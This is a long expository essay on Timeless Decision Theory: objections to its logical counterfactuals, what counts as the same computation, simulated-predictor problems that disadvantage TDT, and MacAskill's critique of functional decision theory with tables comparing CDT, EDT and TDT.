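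Drescher doubted that the graph made sense. He asked what would prevent its arrows from forming loops if they stood for logical inference, and what else they could stand for. He found counterfactuals about physical events intelligible in universes with certain kinds of laws, but wasn't sure that counterfactuals about mathematics were coherent. A commenter raised a related problem. If we suppose that a mathematical truth is false and keep the rest of mathematics, we get a contradiction, from which we can prove any statement, so we could learn nothing from the graph.

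Drescher also asked what the rest of TDT would be for if such a graph existed. The agent could describe its whole situation as a mathematical structure and ask directly whether its one-boxing would lead to a million dollars, without first finding the logical dependencies and then returning to a separate causal graph. Wei Dai, who doubted that TDT needed causal graphs at all, said this was basically his own theory's approach.

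### A boundary around finished computations

Yudkowsky preferred his other suggestion, to treat mathematical knowledge differently depending on how the agent gets it. The agent in the pi-digit problem learned that exactly one of D and E is true by looking at a box, not by proving it. We can therefore put the box in the causal graph as a physical effect of both computations, so that changing D changes the box and not E. Yudkowsky challenged Drescher to find a similar mistake that used mathematical reasoning alone, without observing anything that D and E both affect.

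Drescher answered with the example of an automatic theorem prover. Suppose we give the program a conjecture and it reports that the conjecture is true. We could count this as knowledge from mathematics, because the computer carried out a proof, or from observation, because we read the result on a screen. If it counts as observation, TDT cannot use the theorem when it works out which computations depend on which, and Drescher expected this to cause even worse errors. If it counts as mathematics, the original problem returns, because the predictor could simulate the universe from its laws and initial conditions, establish that they lead to a million dollars in the box, and tell the agent. The agent could then keep its eyes shut and infer the digit from a mathematical fact.

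TDT also cannot simply forbid the agent to learn mathematics from observation. Yudkowsky pointed out that the repair must still handle unreliable calculators, such as two that show 17 and another that shows 18. He suspected that a graph with a single node for the correct answer was too simple for this case. A more principled graph, he thought, would also represent uncertainty about which calculation each machine is performing, since the calculator that shows 18 may be correctly answering a different problem. With either graph, the agent must be able to draw conclusions about mathematics from the displays.

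He then proposed a more specific rule. Whenever a computation finishes running somewhere in the physical world, the agent draws a boundary around it, and treats everything that its result goes on to influence as a physical effect. For the pi-digit problem, the graph is

C → D → physical result of D → box ← physical result of E ← E

The link between C and D is logical, and the others are causal. If the agent sets C to a different output, D and the box change too. E stays the same because it is not a descendant of C. The agent can still use the box as evidence about the digit when it forms its beliefs, but it holds the digit fixed when it considers a different choice.

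This relies on a difference between logical and causal relations. In Yudkowsky's example, an earthquake sets off a burglar alarm. We can infer either from the other, but only the earthquake causes the alarm. Ordinary logical implication has no such direction. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the agent to work out the logical consequences of its supposed output first, with inferences running both ways, and then to trace the physical effects in one direction only. Anything the agent has already observed that its undecided choice helped to produce counts as a physical effect.

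The rule also covers the predictor who simulates the universe. Her simulation has to include the agent's computation, so her report to the agent is a physical effect of that computation, just as the full box is.

The rule follows from a general principle. Yudkowsky thought that C controls another fact only if our uncertainty about the two is correlated in a way that doesn't rely on anyone having already computed C. A correlation can meet this condition if the agent finds it by reading two programs and proving that they must give the same output, without knowing what that output is. The link between C and D in the pi-digit problem also meets the condition, because the agent knows from the description of the predictor that D simulates the agent. The link between C and E doesn't, because the agent finds it only by looking at a box that the predictor filled after running D.

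Without some such rule, xor could connect an agent's choice to any fact. Someone could simulate the agent, check the weather, and truthfully report that exactly one of "the agent one-boxes" and "it is raining" is true. The agent would then seem to control the rain. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc", but he thought it counted in the rule's favour that it also gave the answer he wanted in a Prisoner's Dilemma against "agent X", which is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it.

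### Is the repair circular?

Drescher's main objection to the boundary rule was that it relies on dependence, the notion it is supposed to explain. The rule applies to a physical fact that depends on the agent's choice, such as the million in the box. But Yudkowsky's original definition covers dependence between computations, not between a computation and a physical fact. The arrows in the graph can't supply the missing definition either, because the agent needs to know what depends on what before it can draw them.

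Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing the logical link between C and D from the causal link between each computation and the physical device that runs it. He then stated the rule more exactly. When the agent evaluates a counterfactual, any mathematical knowledge it gained by observing a descendant of its own output, or of that output's logical implications, stays in the causal graph and out of its stock of logical facts. He added that he could hope this was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope".

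This removes part of the circularity. In the pi-digit problem, the agent can use what it knows about the predictor's program to establish the link between C and D without looking at the box. It can then identify the box as a descendant and quarantine what it learned there. This still doesn't explain how to recognize logical implications when the agent has no such exact description of the other computation. Drescher asked for a single write-up of the repaired theory that defined every sense of "dependency" it used, but allowed that the request might be premature.

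A later commenter suggested a simpler rule. The agent would first derive whatever logical consequences of its output it could prove, without using any empirical evidence. It would then put these in a causal graph and proceed as CDT does. This blocks the path from the choice to the box to the digit. Another commenter replied with a game in which an agent that refuses to learn mathematics from physical evidence does badly:

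- The agent picks a number C, which can be 0, 1 or 2.
- A hidden computation gives another number E, also 0, 1 or 2, and a perfect predictor forecasts the agent's pick.
- A screen shows the remainder when E minus the forecast is divided by 3.
- The agent gets 1, 10 or 100 points if E + C leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3.

Suppose the screen shows 0. E is then equal to the forecast, and so to the agent's pick. If the agent picks 0, it can infer that E is 0 and that picking 2 would have been better. If it picks 2, it can infer that E is 2 and that picking 0 would have been better. If it picks 1, E is 1 and the sum is 2, which earns the full 100 points. Picking 1 is the only choice the agent wouldn't regret. By similar reasoning, the agent picks 2 when the screen shows 1, and 0 when it shows 2, so it always gets 100 points. An agent that isn't allowed to infer anything about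 E from the screen has to guess, and averages 37 points.

The game doesn't refute Yudkowsky's version, which lets the agent learn from the screen and only requires it to hold E fixed when it considers a different choice. But the agent gets the 100 points only if it expects to make the stable choice. If it initially treats its three choices as equally likely, the screen gives it no information about E, and all three look equally good.

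### Choosing before looking

Wei Dai's comment solves the pi-digit problem without a boundary. He writes the whole situation as a short program that contains the agent's own code, S:

1. Work out E by checking whether the digit is zero.
2. Work out D by predicting what S would return for the input "box contains $1M".
3. If exactly one of D and E is true, run S on "box contains $1M" and pay out according to its choice. Otherwise, run S on "box is empty" and do the same.

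The agent looks for the responses to these inputs that give the highest expected payout over the whole program. If the box is empty, the agent should take both boxes. If the box contains the million, the agent compares the $900,100 for one-boxing with the $101,000 for two-boxing and takes one box. When S then receives the input "box contains $1M", it repeats the calculation and returns "one-box".

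The agent never infers the digit from its choice, because it works out what depends on what without using its input, including the fact that the box is full. It therefore can't assume that exactly one of D and E is true. Without that premise, even Yudkowsky's inferential definition would count E as independent of C.

Drescher called the solution "very elegant", but thought that the way Wei Dai wrote the program might assume the conclusion. The program uses S for both the prediction and the choice, so any change to S changes both. Drescher proposed an alternative for the ordinary transparent-boxes problem, in which the predictor runs a separate function, S1, that always returns a fixed answer. S and S1 agree, but if S had returned something else, S1 would not have changed. The agent then does better by taking both boxes. Drescher noted that this is "precisely what a causalist asserts".

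Wei Dai answered that S is the agent's actual code, not a variable that a programmer may insert wherever it is convenient. The agent works out which programs it might be part of by checking which of them run that code on the inputs it has received. Another commenter thought that Drescher's two programs described different problems, and that if the story fits both, it leaves something out. In one program the predictor consults the agent's code, and in the other she consults someone else's, or the agent has no real choice.

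Drescher replied that the story gives all the physical facts. The two programs have the same causal structure and pay the same amount for whatever the agent actually does. They differ only on what would have happened if the agent had done something else, and he thought a decision theory should itself determine that. He agreed that Wei Dai had written the correct program, but said someone still had to explain why it was correct.

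## When do two agents count as running the same computation?

An agent who follows TDT chooses for every instance of its computation, but the theory has no test for what counts as an instance. For example, Drescher's functions S and S1 return the same answer, but an agent takes one box if it treats them as one computation and both boxes if it treats them as two.

The easiest case is an exact copy. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each knows the other is identical, they can't communicate, and each cares only about its own score.

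| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent intervenes on its own act and holds the twin's act fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both twins do this calculation, so both defect and get 1.

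A TDT agent intervenes on the output that determines both acts:

agent's act ← output of the shared program → twin's act

If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 2. If it is "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates, purely to raise its own score. It ignores the 3 and the 0 in the table because they would require two identical deterministic programs to give different outputs.

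Many decision theorists accept the dominance argument in the twin case too and think it is rational to defect against a perfect copy, so the case won't persuade a two-boxer. But TDT clearly recommends cooperating with the copy, and we can ask how alike two agents must be for that recommendation to hold.

### How alike do the agents have to be?

If the twin's program is written in a different language but computes the same function, TDT should treat the two programs as instances of one computation. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives the example of a TDT agent that converts every dollar amount to yen before deciding. The conversion doesn't change the agent's choice, and the agent should be able to prove this.

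The agent still has to notice when another program is running the same computation. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognize its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function, so any agent will overlook some instances of its own algorithm.

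A cautious agent could compare its source code with its opponent's character by character. The program CliqueBot cooperates if and only if the two are identical. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but a CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that contains one extra comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of mathematical provability to construct agents without this weakness. These agents read each other's code and can cooperate even if it differs, but they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Shared code is therefore not necessary for cooperation. However, these agents rely on what they can prove about their opponents, which doesn't tell TDT when to regard an opponent as another instance of itself.

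Agents can also run the same decision procedure with different goals. Even the twins differ in this way, since each wants points for itself. In a symmetric game, each can still assume that the other will choose as it does, because exchanging the players along with their goals leaves the game unchanged. But if the second player gets two extra points whenever it defects, it gets 2 when both cooperate and 3 when both defect, so it would defect even if the two acts were certain to match. The first player can then no longer assume that the other will choose as it does, although both run TDT.

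The inputs may differ as well. Yudkowsky counts inputs as part of a computation, so twins in a red room and a blue room are strictly running different computations. Their choices still match if the program ignores the colour of the room. The commenter with the yen example also imagined an agent that behaves exactly like TDT unless a walrus is nearby. In a problem without walruses, it makes the same choice as an ordinary TDT agent. To use this fact, an agent would have to prove that the two give the same output in this problem, without first proving what that output is. The commenter thought this would be "crazy-hard" in general, though much easier for agents that really are the same.

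Finally, the hardware may fail. Suppose the twin's machine reverses its output with probability f.

- If the shared output is "cooperate", the agent gets 2 unless the twin's machine fails, so cooperating is worth 2(1 − f).
- If the shared output is "defect", the agent gets 1 normally and 3 after a failure, so defecting is worth (1 − f) + 3f, or 1 + 2f.

Cooperating is better if f is below 25%. If the agent's own machine is the unreliable one, outputting "cooperate" is worth 2 + f and outputting "defect" is worth 1 − f, so "cooperate" is always better.

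Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. This opponent is equivalent to a twin with f at 20%, so cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. These values are easy to calculate from a causal graph in which the opponent's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a random variable. The graph is harder to get, because an agent that searched the world for perfect copies of itself wouldn't find this opponent. Soares and Fallenstein find it even less clear how to handle algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

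### Which program is the agent running?

These comparisons assume that we know which program each agent runs. The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *What Program Are You?*, argued that no physical object corresponds to a unique program. We can describe an object as a program working on some data, but there are many ways to draw the line between the two. He gives two extremes:

- The laws of physics are the program, and the arrangement of particles is the data. Every object then runs the same program, so an agent that chooses for all instances of its program chooses as though it controlled every object in the universe.
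- Each distinct physical state is a program of its own, with no data. The agent then controls only itself.

Under the second description, TDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's copy counts as running the same program only if it is in exactly the same physical state as the agent.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Hanson's post that "this computation" means his formula, not the agent's whole brain. TDT assumes that the agent makes its decisions by evaluating that formula.

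He compared supposing the formula's output with reading a pocket calculator that displays 6 when someone types 3 + 3. We could take the display as evidence about the sum, about this kind of circuit, or about whether 3 + 3 is even. We may at first learn different things about a second calculator from each interpretation, but if our reasoning is sound, they won't contradict one another. So we don't have to decide which computation the calculator is "really" performing. He thought a TDT agent doesn't have to decide this about itself either. An agent that reasons poorly may overlook some of its instances, and then all of them do worse.

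He also denied that the agent would seem to control the laws of physics. When the agent supposes that it produces a particular output, it should infer nothing about those laws unless it already knows that they rule out one of its options. It can then stop considering that option.

This reply relies on a component that nobody knew how to build, one that works out what would follow if a computation had an output that it may not actually have. Yudkowsky called it a "magic module" to remind himself that he didn't understand it. He challenged readers to find a case in which it matters which computation an agent regards itself as, provided that the agent can make general mathematical inferences. One commenter suggested a Prisoner's Dilemma between players whose programs or data differ, which raises the question of whether one player should regard itself as controlling both choices or only its own.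 Yudkowsky answered that an observer who learned one player's output would face the same question about what to infer about the other, so the problem wasn't special to TDT.

But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, an observer only has to update on the output, whereas a TDT agent has to suppose an output and keep some other facts fixed. In Drescher's example with A6 and A7, an agent that supposes it chooses an action should infer that its other instances choose it too, but must not infer that the action is the best one. Even an agent with an excellent theory of ordinary inference could change the wrong facts when it supposes an output, as in the pi-digit problem.

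Wei Dai suggested treating the division into program and data as an input to the theory, just as EDT takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given. This is reasonable for an artificial agent, whose designers will usually have made the division already. The division is less obvious for people, and another commenter thought that calling something an input can end an investigation too early. For example, we could "solve" every game by telling players to do whatever is best given their prior beliefs about their opponents. Anyone satisfied with that answer would never have discovered Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

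Another suggestion was to treat whatever we fully control and can hold constant throughout the problem as the program, and everything else as data. The program would be a memorized strategy for someone playing a repeated game, and only part of their mind for someone worried about procrastination. This fits how people set up such problems, but it assumes that we know what we control, which is what TDT is meant to determine.

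Defenders of TDT pointed out that CDT needs an account of identity too. CDT takes for granted that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma won't identify with both players and choose among all four combinations of acts. A causal theorist can at least defend this assumption by saying that one player's decision has no physical influence on the other's act. TDT can't use this criterion, because it tells agents to choose for instances of their computation that they can't physically influence.

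Yudkowsky left open the part of Hanson's question about whether "this computation" should refer to his formula or to the agent's approximation of it. A real agent may be able only to approximate the formula, so its choice may differ from the formula's true output. If the predictor evaluates the formula exactly and the agent identifies with its own approximation, the agent needs some further reason to think that its choice and the prediction are linked.

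### Why isn't it enough for the outputs to match?

Two agents can produce the same output without running the same computation. Yudkowsky's agent X, for example, is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Suppose you play a Prisoner's Dilemma against it and defect, so that your output matches the paper's. If matching outputs were enough to make the computations the same, you should suppose that if you had cooperated, the paper would have read "Cooperate", and you would have got 2 instead of 1.

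But if you had cooperated, the paper would still have said "Defect", and you would have got 0. You and the paper match only because you defect, so you can't rely on the match when you consider cooperating. Yudkowsky's principle from the pi-digit discussion gives the same result, because you can't know that the paper matches you until you know that you will defect. With a twin, you can find out by comparing its program with yours.

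However, the link between two agents doesn't require a common origin. An agent might find that, by pure chance, its opponent has exactly the same source code. Commenters argued that the agent should certainly cooperate, and TDT also implies this, because if one program's output were different, the other's would still match it.

Some participants in the LessWrong debates would also cooperate with opponents whose code they couldn't read. They argued that everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma is trying to answer the same question of what the smart thing to do is. If a general argument shows that defecting is smart, it applies to every player, and they all get a payoff of 1. They concluded that it is inconsistent to apply the argument to all the players and still call their choices logically independent. A sceptic replied that nobody had shown how the strength of the link between players' choices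 varies with their similarity, and guessed that the link is negligible between any two living people.

The argument works best for players who know they reach their choices by the same reasoning. Someone who defects out of habit or spite may give the same answer as a person who has worked through the argument. But such an opponent is more like the piece of paper than the twin, because they would defect whatever the argument's conclusion.

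### A simulation of someone else's theory

So far, recognizing another instance of its computation has only helped the TDT agent. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted in 2012, describes a problem in which other agents do better because they are not running its computation. A truthful predictor presents the usual two boxes and says she has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. The other box holds $1,000 as usual.

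A TDT agent reasons as it does in Newcomb's problem. Its choice and the simulation's are outputs of the same computation, so p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do the same, because it can work out that the simulated TDT agent took one box. Its own choice is then no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1. If the transparent box held $999,999 instead of $1,000, a two-boxer would get $1,999,999, while the TDT agent would still get only $1,000,000.

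The predictor can simulate "this very problem" without nesting simulations endlessly, because the simulated agent only has to hear the same announcement and choose. Once the agent has chosen, the predictor can stop the simulation without deciding what is in the simulated boxes.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the problem looks fair, since only actual and predicted choices affect the payoff. It may still seem rigged because, as one commenter observed, we can make any theory win by writing it into the story, even "alphabetic decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But the predictor here doesn't check which theory the real agent follows. She would pay a TDT agent $1,001,000 if it took both boxes while the simulation took one.

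Others replied that the agents face different problems because they have different information. Every agent except the TDT agent knows that it is not the simulation. The TDT agent doesn't know this because of the theory it follows, and no choice it makes could change that. One participant concluded that this is unfair in a way that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't capture.

The post's second problem suggests that changing TDT won't remove the difficulty. The predictor presents ten boxes and lets the agent take only one. She has put $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. The TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which means the money is in box 1 and the agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. A commenter noted that we can write the same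 problem for any other theory, so perhaps no theory does best in every problem of this kind.

### Could the agent treat the simulation as someone else?

A TDT agent in the two-box problem gets $1,000 if it reasons like a CDT agent. Suppose it thinks, "The simulation and I are separate. It has already taken one box, so the million is there, and I can take both." The simulated agent hears the same announcement and follows the same theory, so it reasons the same way and takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty.

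In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about groups of agents whose choices are correlated. A member of a small group might lose little by defecting, because its defection makes any given opponent only slightly more likely to defect. But an agent in a large group can't join a small one by randomizing its decisions, because the other members have the same reason to randomize and will do so too.

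To choose differently from its simulation, an agent needs some difference between the two. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a comment giving the program's name. Each can read its own code, and the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice.

- Alice finds that the simulated code is exactly the same as its own. If Alice takes both boxes, so does the simulation, so Alice takes one box and gets $1,000,000.
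- Bob finds a difference. The simulation was a copy of Alice looking at Alice's code, and it took one box. Bob can take both boxes without changing this, and gets $1,001,000.

Both programs can follow the same strategy of taking one box if the simulated code is identical to their own and taking both boxes otherwise. Alice does no worse than before, and Bob gains $1,000. The post's author was concerned that such strategies would turn TDT agents into CliqueBots. If a comment is enough to make Bob a different agent from Alice, they may have no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

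Bob's defender answered that Alice and Bob should still cooperate. Each sees an opponent that is identical except for its name, and they have the same algorithm and equivalent information, so they will make the same choice. A critic thought this was cheating, because Bob looks at the same code both times, yet treats Alice as identical when that leads to cooperation and as different when that pays an extra $1,000. According to the critic, two agents are either functionally identical or they aren't, and an agent can't look for excuses to change its answer.

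The defender replied that Bob should ask whether its choice is linked to Alice's in the problems they each face. Two identical agents may choose differently if their problems differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob is looking at Alice, who is looking at Bob, whereas in the box problem, Bob is looking at a simulation of Alice, who is looking at Alice. After a long exchange, the critic accepted the distinction.

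We can compare two agents' situations more precisely by swapping their names. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging "Alice" and "Bob" everywhere turns Alice's situation into Bob's and Bob's into Alice's, so nothing relevant to the choice distinguishes them. In the box problem, Alice knows "the simulated code is the same as mine" and Bob knows "the simulated code is different from mine". Exchanging the names doesn't make these the same. Bob and the simulation run the same algorithm on different inputs, which makes them different computations in Yudkowsky's terms. Bob can therefore two-box without giving up TDT.

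This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves two difficulties. First, TDT has no rule for which differences in input to ignore. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob also have different inputs if we count their names, and they cooperate only if both ignore this difference. The defender could only hope that Alice and Bob's algorithm would summarize the situation in the right way. Second, an agent that ignored whichever differences led to the best outcome for it would already need to know what its choice affects.

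The other difficulty is that the strategy depends on what the predictor reveals. If she says only that she simulated some TDT agent, or describes a range of programs from which she picked one, neither Alice nor Bob can rule out being the simulation, so both should take one box. Even if she reveals the code, the program she simulated still has to take one box, while every other version of TDT can take both. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, a follow-up by the same author, considers such strategies and notes that slight changes to the problem remove the opportunity to use them.

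### When the predictor might have simulated either theory

The apparent discrimination against TDT disappears if CDT and TDT agents are equally likely to be simulated. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box.

The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. On average, a TDT agent gets $500,000 by taking one box, and a CDT agent gets $501,000 by taking both. The commenter who proposed this version gave TDT's average as $500,500, and another commenter gave that figure for CDT, but both figures are arithmetic mistakes.

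CDT agents still get $1,000 more than TDT agents, but TDT agents would not gain if TDT also recommended two-boxing, because the opaque box would then always be empty. The table shows the average payoff to an agent who follows one of the two theories, depending on what each theory recommends.

| | Other theory recommends one box | Other theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
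| Agent's theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

An agent does $499,000 better if its own theory recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* therefore said that CDT makes a mistake here, but that the mistake costs CDT agents less than it costs TDT agents. CDT agents get the million whenever the predictor simulates a TDT agent, while TDT agents find an empty box whenever she simulates a CDT agent. Another commenter described this as a problem in which even the best an agent can do is worse than what some other agent can do.

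This defence is awkward for a one-boxer who relies on comparing winnings, because here the two-boxers finish richer. TDT's defenders give their own version of Lewis's reply, that the extra $1,000 was never available to them. This is consistent, because they compare the options their theory makes possible for the agent. But they must then give up the simpler argument that the better theory is the one whose followers leave with more money.

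Wei Dai posted a similar result, without boxes, in the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent submits a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against programs that run TDT and know the submitted program's code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each TDT program is equally likely to face another TDT program or the submitted one.

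If the agent submits a CDT program, a TDT program calculates an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0, or 2.5, from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6. If the agent submits a TDT program, all the programs cooperate and the agent's program gets 5. An agent that follows TDT would therefore submit a CDT program. If it had to play the game itself and could rewrite its own code, it would stop following TDT.

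Yudkowsky answered that he had designed TDT for problems in which the other party responds directly to the agent's choice. In Wei Dai's game, the other programs can also respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs. Yudkowsky also suggested that the TDT programs might do better to defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, so that nobody would have a reason to submit one. Whether this deters anyone depends on whether the TDT programs settle their policy before or after the agent decides what to submit. He listed the question of who acts first in such "timeless" negotiations as another open problem.

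## What if the predictor never runs the agent's computation?

In the cases where TDT takes one box, the predictor has somehow worked out the output of the agent's computation, usually by simulating the agent. But Newcomb's problem says only that she is accurate. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that she could forecast choices in many other ways:

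- Scots may tend to take one box and the English both, and she may know the agent's nationality.
- She may know how the agent has behaved in the past.
- She may have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave that box behind.

In none of these cases is she plausibly running the agent's algorithm or anything like it. MacAskill's target is functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, and his argument has four steps:

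1. A predictor can be accurate without running or representing the agent's algorithm, and most methods of prediction do neither.
2. When an FDT agent supposes a different choice, it changes only what depends on its algorithm's output. It ignores every other correlation between choice and prediction, as CDT does.
3. FDT therefore takes both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems.
4. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT.

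Step 1 is about Newcomb's problem, so it applies to any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the predictor only as someone who has been right 99% of the time. They later add that we can assume she builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. FDT's argument for one-boxing relies on this assumption.

Step 2 carries over to TDT for a slightly different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out mere correlation with the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. TDT gets the same result from its graph, because the agent recomputes only the descendants of its output, and its nationality isn't one of them. A Scot who knows he is Scottish also already knows everything the predictor used, so there is no leftover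 correlation for a logical node to explain.

The "vast majority" in step 3 refers to the number of prediction methods, not their accuracy, and a predictor using nationality alone would hardly be right 99% of the time. MacAskill notes, however, that a Newcomb problem only requires a predictor that does better than chance. Step 4 applies to TDT because Yudkowsky designed it to take one box. Yudkowsky's example of Andy specifies an exact copy, but people had been one-boxing in the ordinary version of the problem, which doesn't specify one.

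A defender of FDT could claim that the prediction depends on the agent's decision in some broader sense, even if the predictor uses statistics. MacAskill replies that we can't check this without an account of FDT's counterfactuals, and calls the theory a "promissory note". Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, answered that CDT is in the same position, because it takes a problem's causal structure as given. He conceded that a method for learning causal structure might seem easier to find than one for learning logical dependence.

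### Three predictors who are right equally often

Suppose that three predictors are each right 99% of the time, and that half the people they meet take one box.

The simulator runs the agent's computation, with a 1% chance of error:

prediction ← output of the agent's computation → choice

As in the standard problem, EDT and TDT take one box and CDT takes both.

The trait reader checks for a trait that half the population has. Of the people with the trait, 99% take one box, and of those without it, 99% take both. She fills the box for everyone with the trait and for nobody else:

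prediction ← trait → output of the agent's computation → choice

CDT takes both boxes again, and so does TDT. The trait is not a descendant of the agent's output, so an agent that doesn't know whether it has the trait puts the chance of a full box at 50% under both options.

EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent knows. If the trait is a gene the agent can't detect, one-boxing is evidence that the agent has the gene, so EDT recommends taking one box. If the trait is nationality, the agent presumably knows it already. A commenter on MacAskill's post noted that an English one-boxer then has no chance of getting the million, so EDT too might recommend taking both boxes.

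The copier makes no forecast of her own. She finds one that somebody else made earlier and copies it. If the earlier forecaster simulated the agent, the graph is

copied prediction ← earlier forecast ← output of the agent's computation → choice

If the earlier forecaster read the trait, it is

copied prediction ← earlier forecast ← trait → output of the agent's computation → choice

| Predictor | CDT | EDT | TDT |
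|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the agent | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Reads a trait the agent can't detect | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Reads a trait the agent knows it has or lacks | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Copies a forecast based on a simulation | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Copies a forecast based on a trait | Both boxes | Depends on whether the agent knows the trait | Both boxes |

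The copier example shows that TDT can take one box against a predictor who has never run the agent's computation. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar example, in which a scribe writes down whatever the calculator in Paris displays. She does no arithmetic, but if the calculator had displayed a different number, she would have written that number instead. For TDT, it is enough that the forecast comes from the computation's output, however many people copied it along the way.

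This complicates one of MacAskill's examples, in which the predictor goes by the agent's past behaviour. Such a predictor may in effect be a copier. If the agent faced the same choice last year and ran the same computation, then last year's choice was an instance of that computation, and a forecast based on that choice is a descendant of the computation's output. But the agent has since gained a year of memories, including the memory of that choice, and TDT has no rule for whether these make this year's computation a different one.

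The trait reader is right about 99% of the general population, but she may be less accurate about agents that follow TDT. An agent that strictly follows TDT takes both boxes whether or not it has the trait, so if half of TDT's followers have the trait, she is right about only half of them. A commenter on MacAskill's post raised a similar difficulty for the smoking lesion. The commenter argued that a decision procedure that "has a disposition to smoke" is not FDT, so it makes no sense to specify a theory mathematically and then ask what it would do if it had the lesion. The trait reader can be accurate about TDT's followers only if the trait affects which computation they run or how reliably they carry it out.

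### When the statistics include the agent's own computation

If people with the same trait run the same computation, statistics about them may depend on the agent's output after all. In his comments on the critique, Demski thought this could well explain the pattern among Scots. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with why they take both boxes. If one of these readers supposes that he takes one box, he should perhaps suppose that the others do too. Demski added that the connection with the prediction would be much weaker than usual, since a change in 10% of Scots might not alter the forecast.

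Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. Suppose she has records of how Scots chose in the past, and 10% of the Scots in them ran the agent's computation. Of the other 90%, one in twenty took one box. If the computation outputs "two-box", 4.5% of the recorded Scots took one box, and if it outputs "one-box", 14.5% did.

A predictor who forecasts whatever the majority did will forecast two-boxing in both cases, so a TDT agent takes both boxes. But if half of the other Scots took one box, the share of one-boxers is 45% or 55%, depending on the agent's output. The forecast then matches that output, and the agent takes one box. Alternatively, the predictor might fill the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxers in her records. Then p₁ exceeds p₂ by 10 percentage points regardless of how the other Scots chose, which is a hundred times the difference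 that one-boxing requires.

Another commenter considered the extreme case, in which Scots are known for following FDT. FDT might then recommend that a Scot take one box. So to work out what TDT recommends when a predictor uses statistics, we need to know how the people in those statistics made their choices.

### Is two-boxing the wrong answer?

If none of the people in the predictor's statistics run the agent's computation, TDT clearly takes both boxes. A defender can accept this verdict, as Demski suggested to MacAskill. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

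Many of the replies under the critique accept the verdict anyway. One commenter wrote that of course two-boxing is right if the agent's nationality determines what is in the box. Another counted the verdict in FDT's favour and would have worried about a theory that recommended one-boxing. A third thought the crucial difference was how easily the agent can make the predictor wrong. A predictor who simulates the agent will have foreseen a decision to take both boxes, but the nationality predictor will still have expected a Scot to take one, so a Scot who takes both leaves with $1,001,000.

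Demski was more sympathetic to MacAskill. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more often than we would like, for example when the agent can simulate the predictor. He preferred to treat such cases as requirements for a good theory of logical counterfactuals. But he wasn't sure that we want to one-box against very weak prediction methods, and he suggested that some problems may be Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT.

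The winnings seem to support MacAskill. Suppose there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, and 99% of the Scots and 1% of the English take one box. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, exactly as they do against a simulator. But one-boxers average more only because nearly all of them are Scottish, and every Scot finds a full box while every English person finds an empty one. Among people of the same nationality, two-boxers always get $1,000 more.

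The chewing-gum problem has the same pattern, with carriers of the gene in place of the English. Anyone who thinks it is right to chew gum has the same reason to take both boxes against the nationality predictor.

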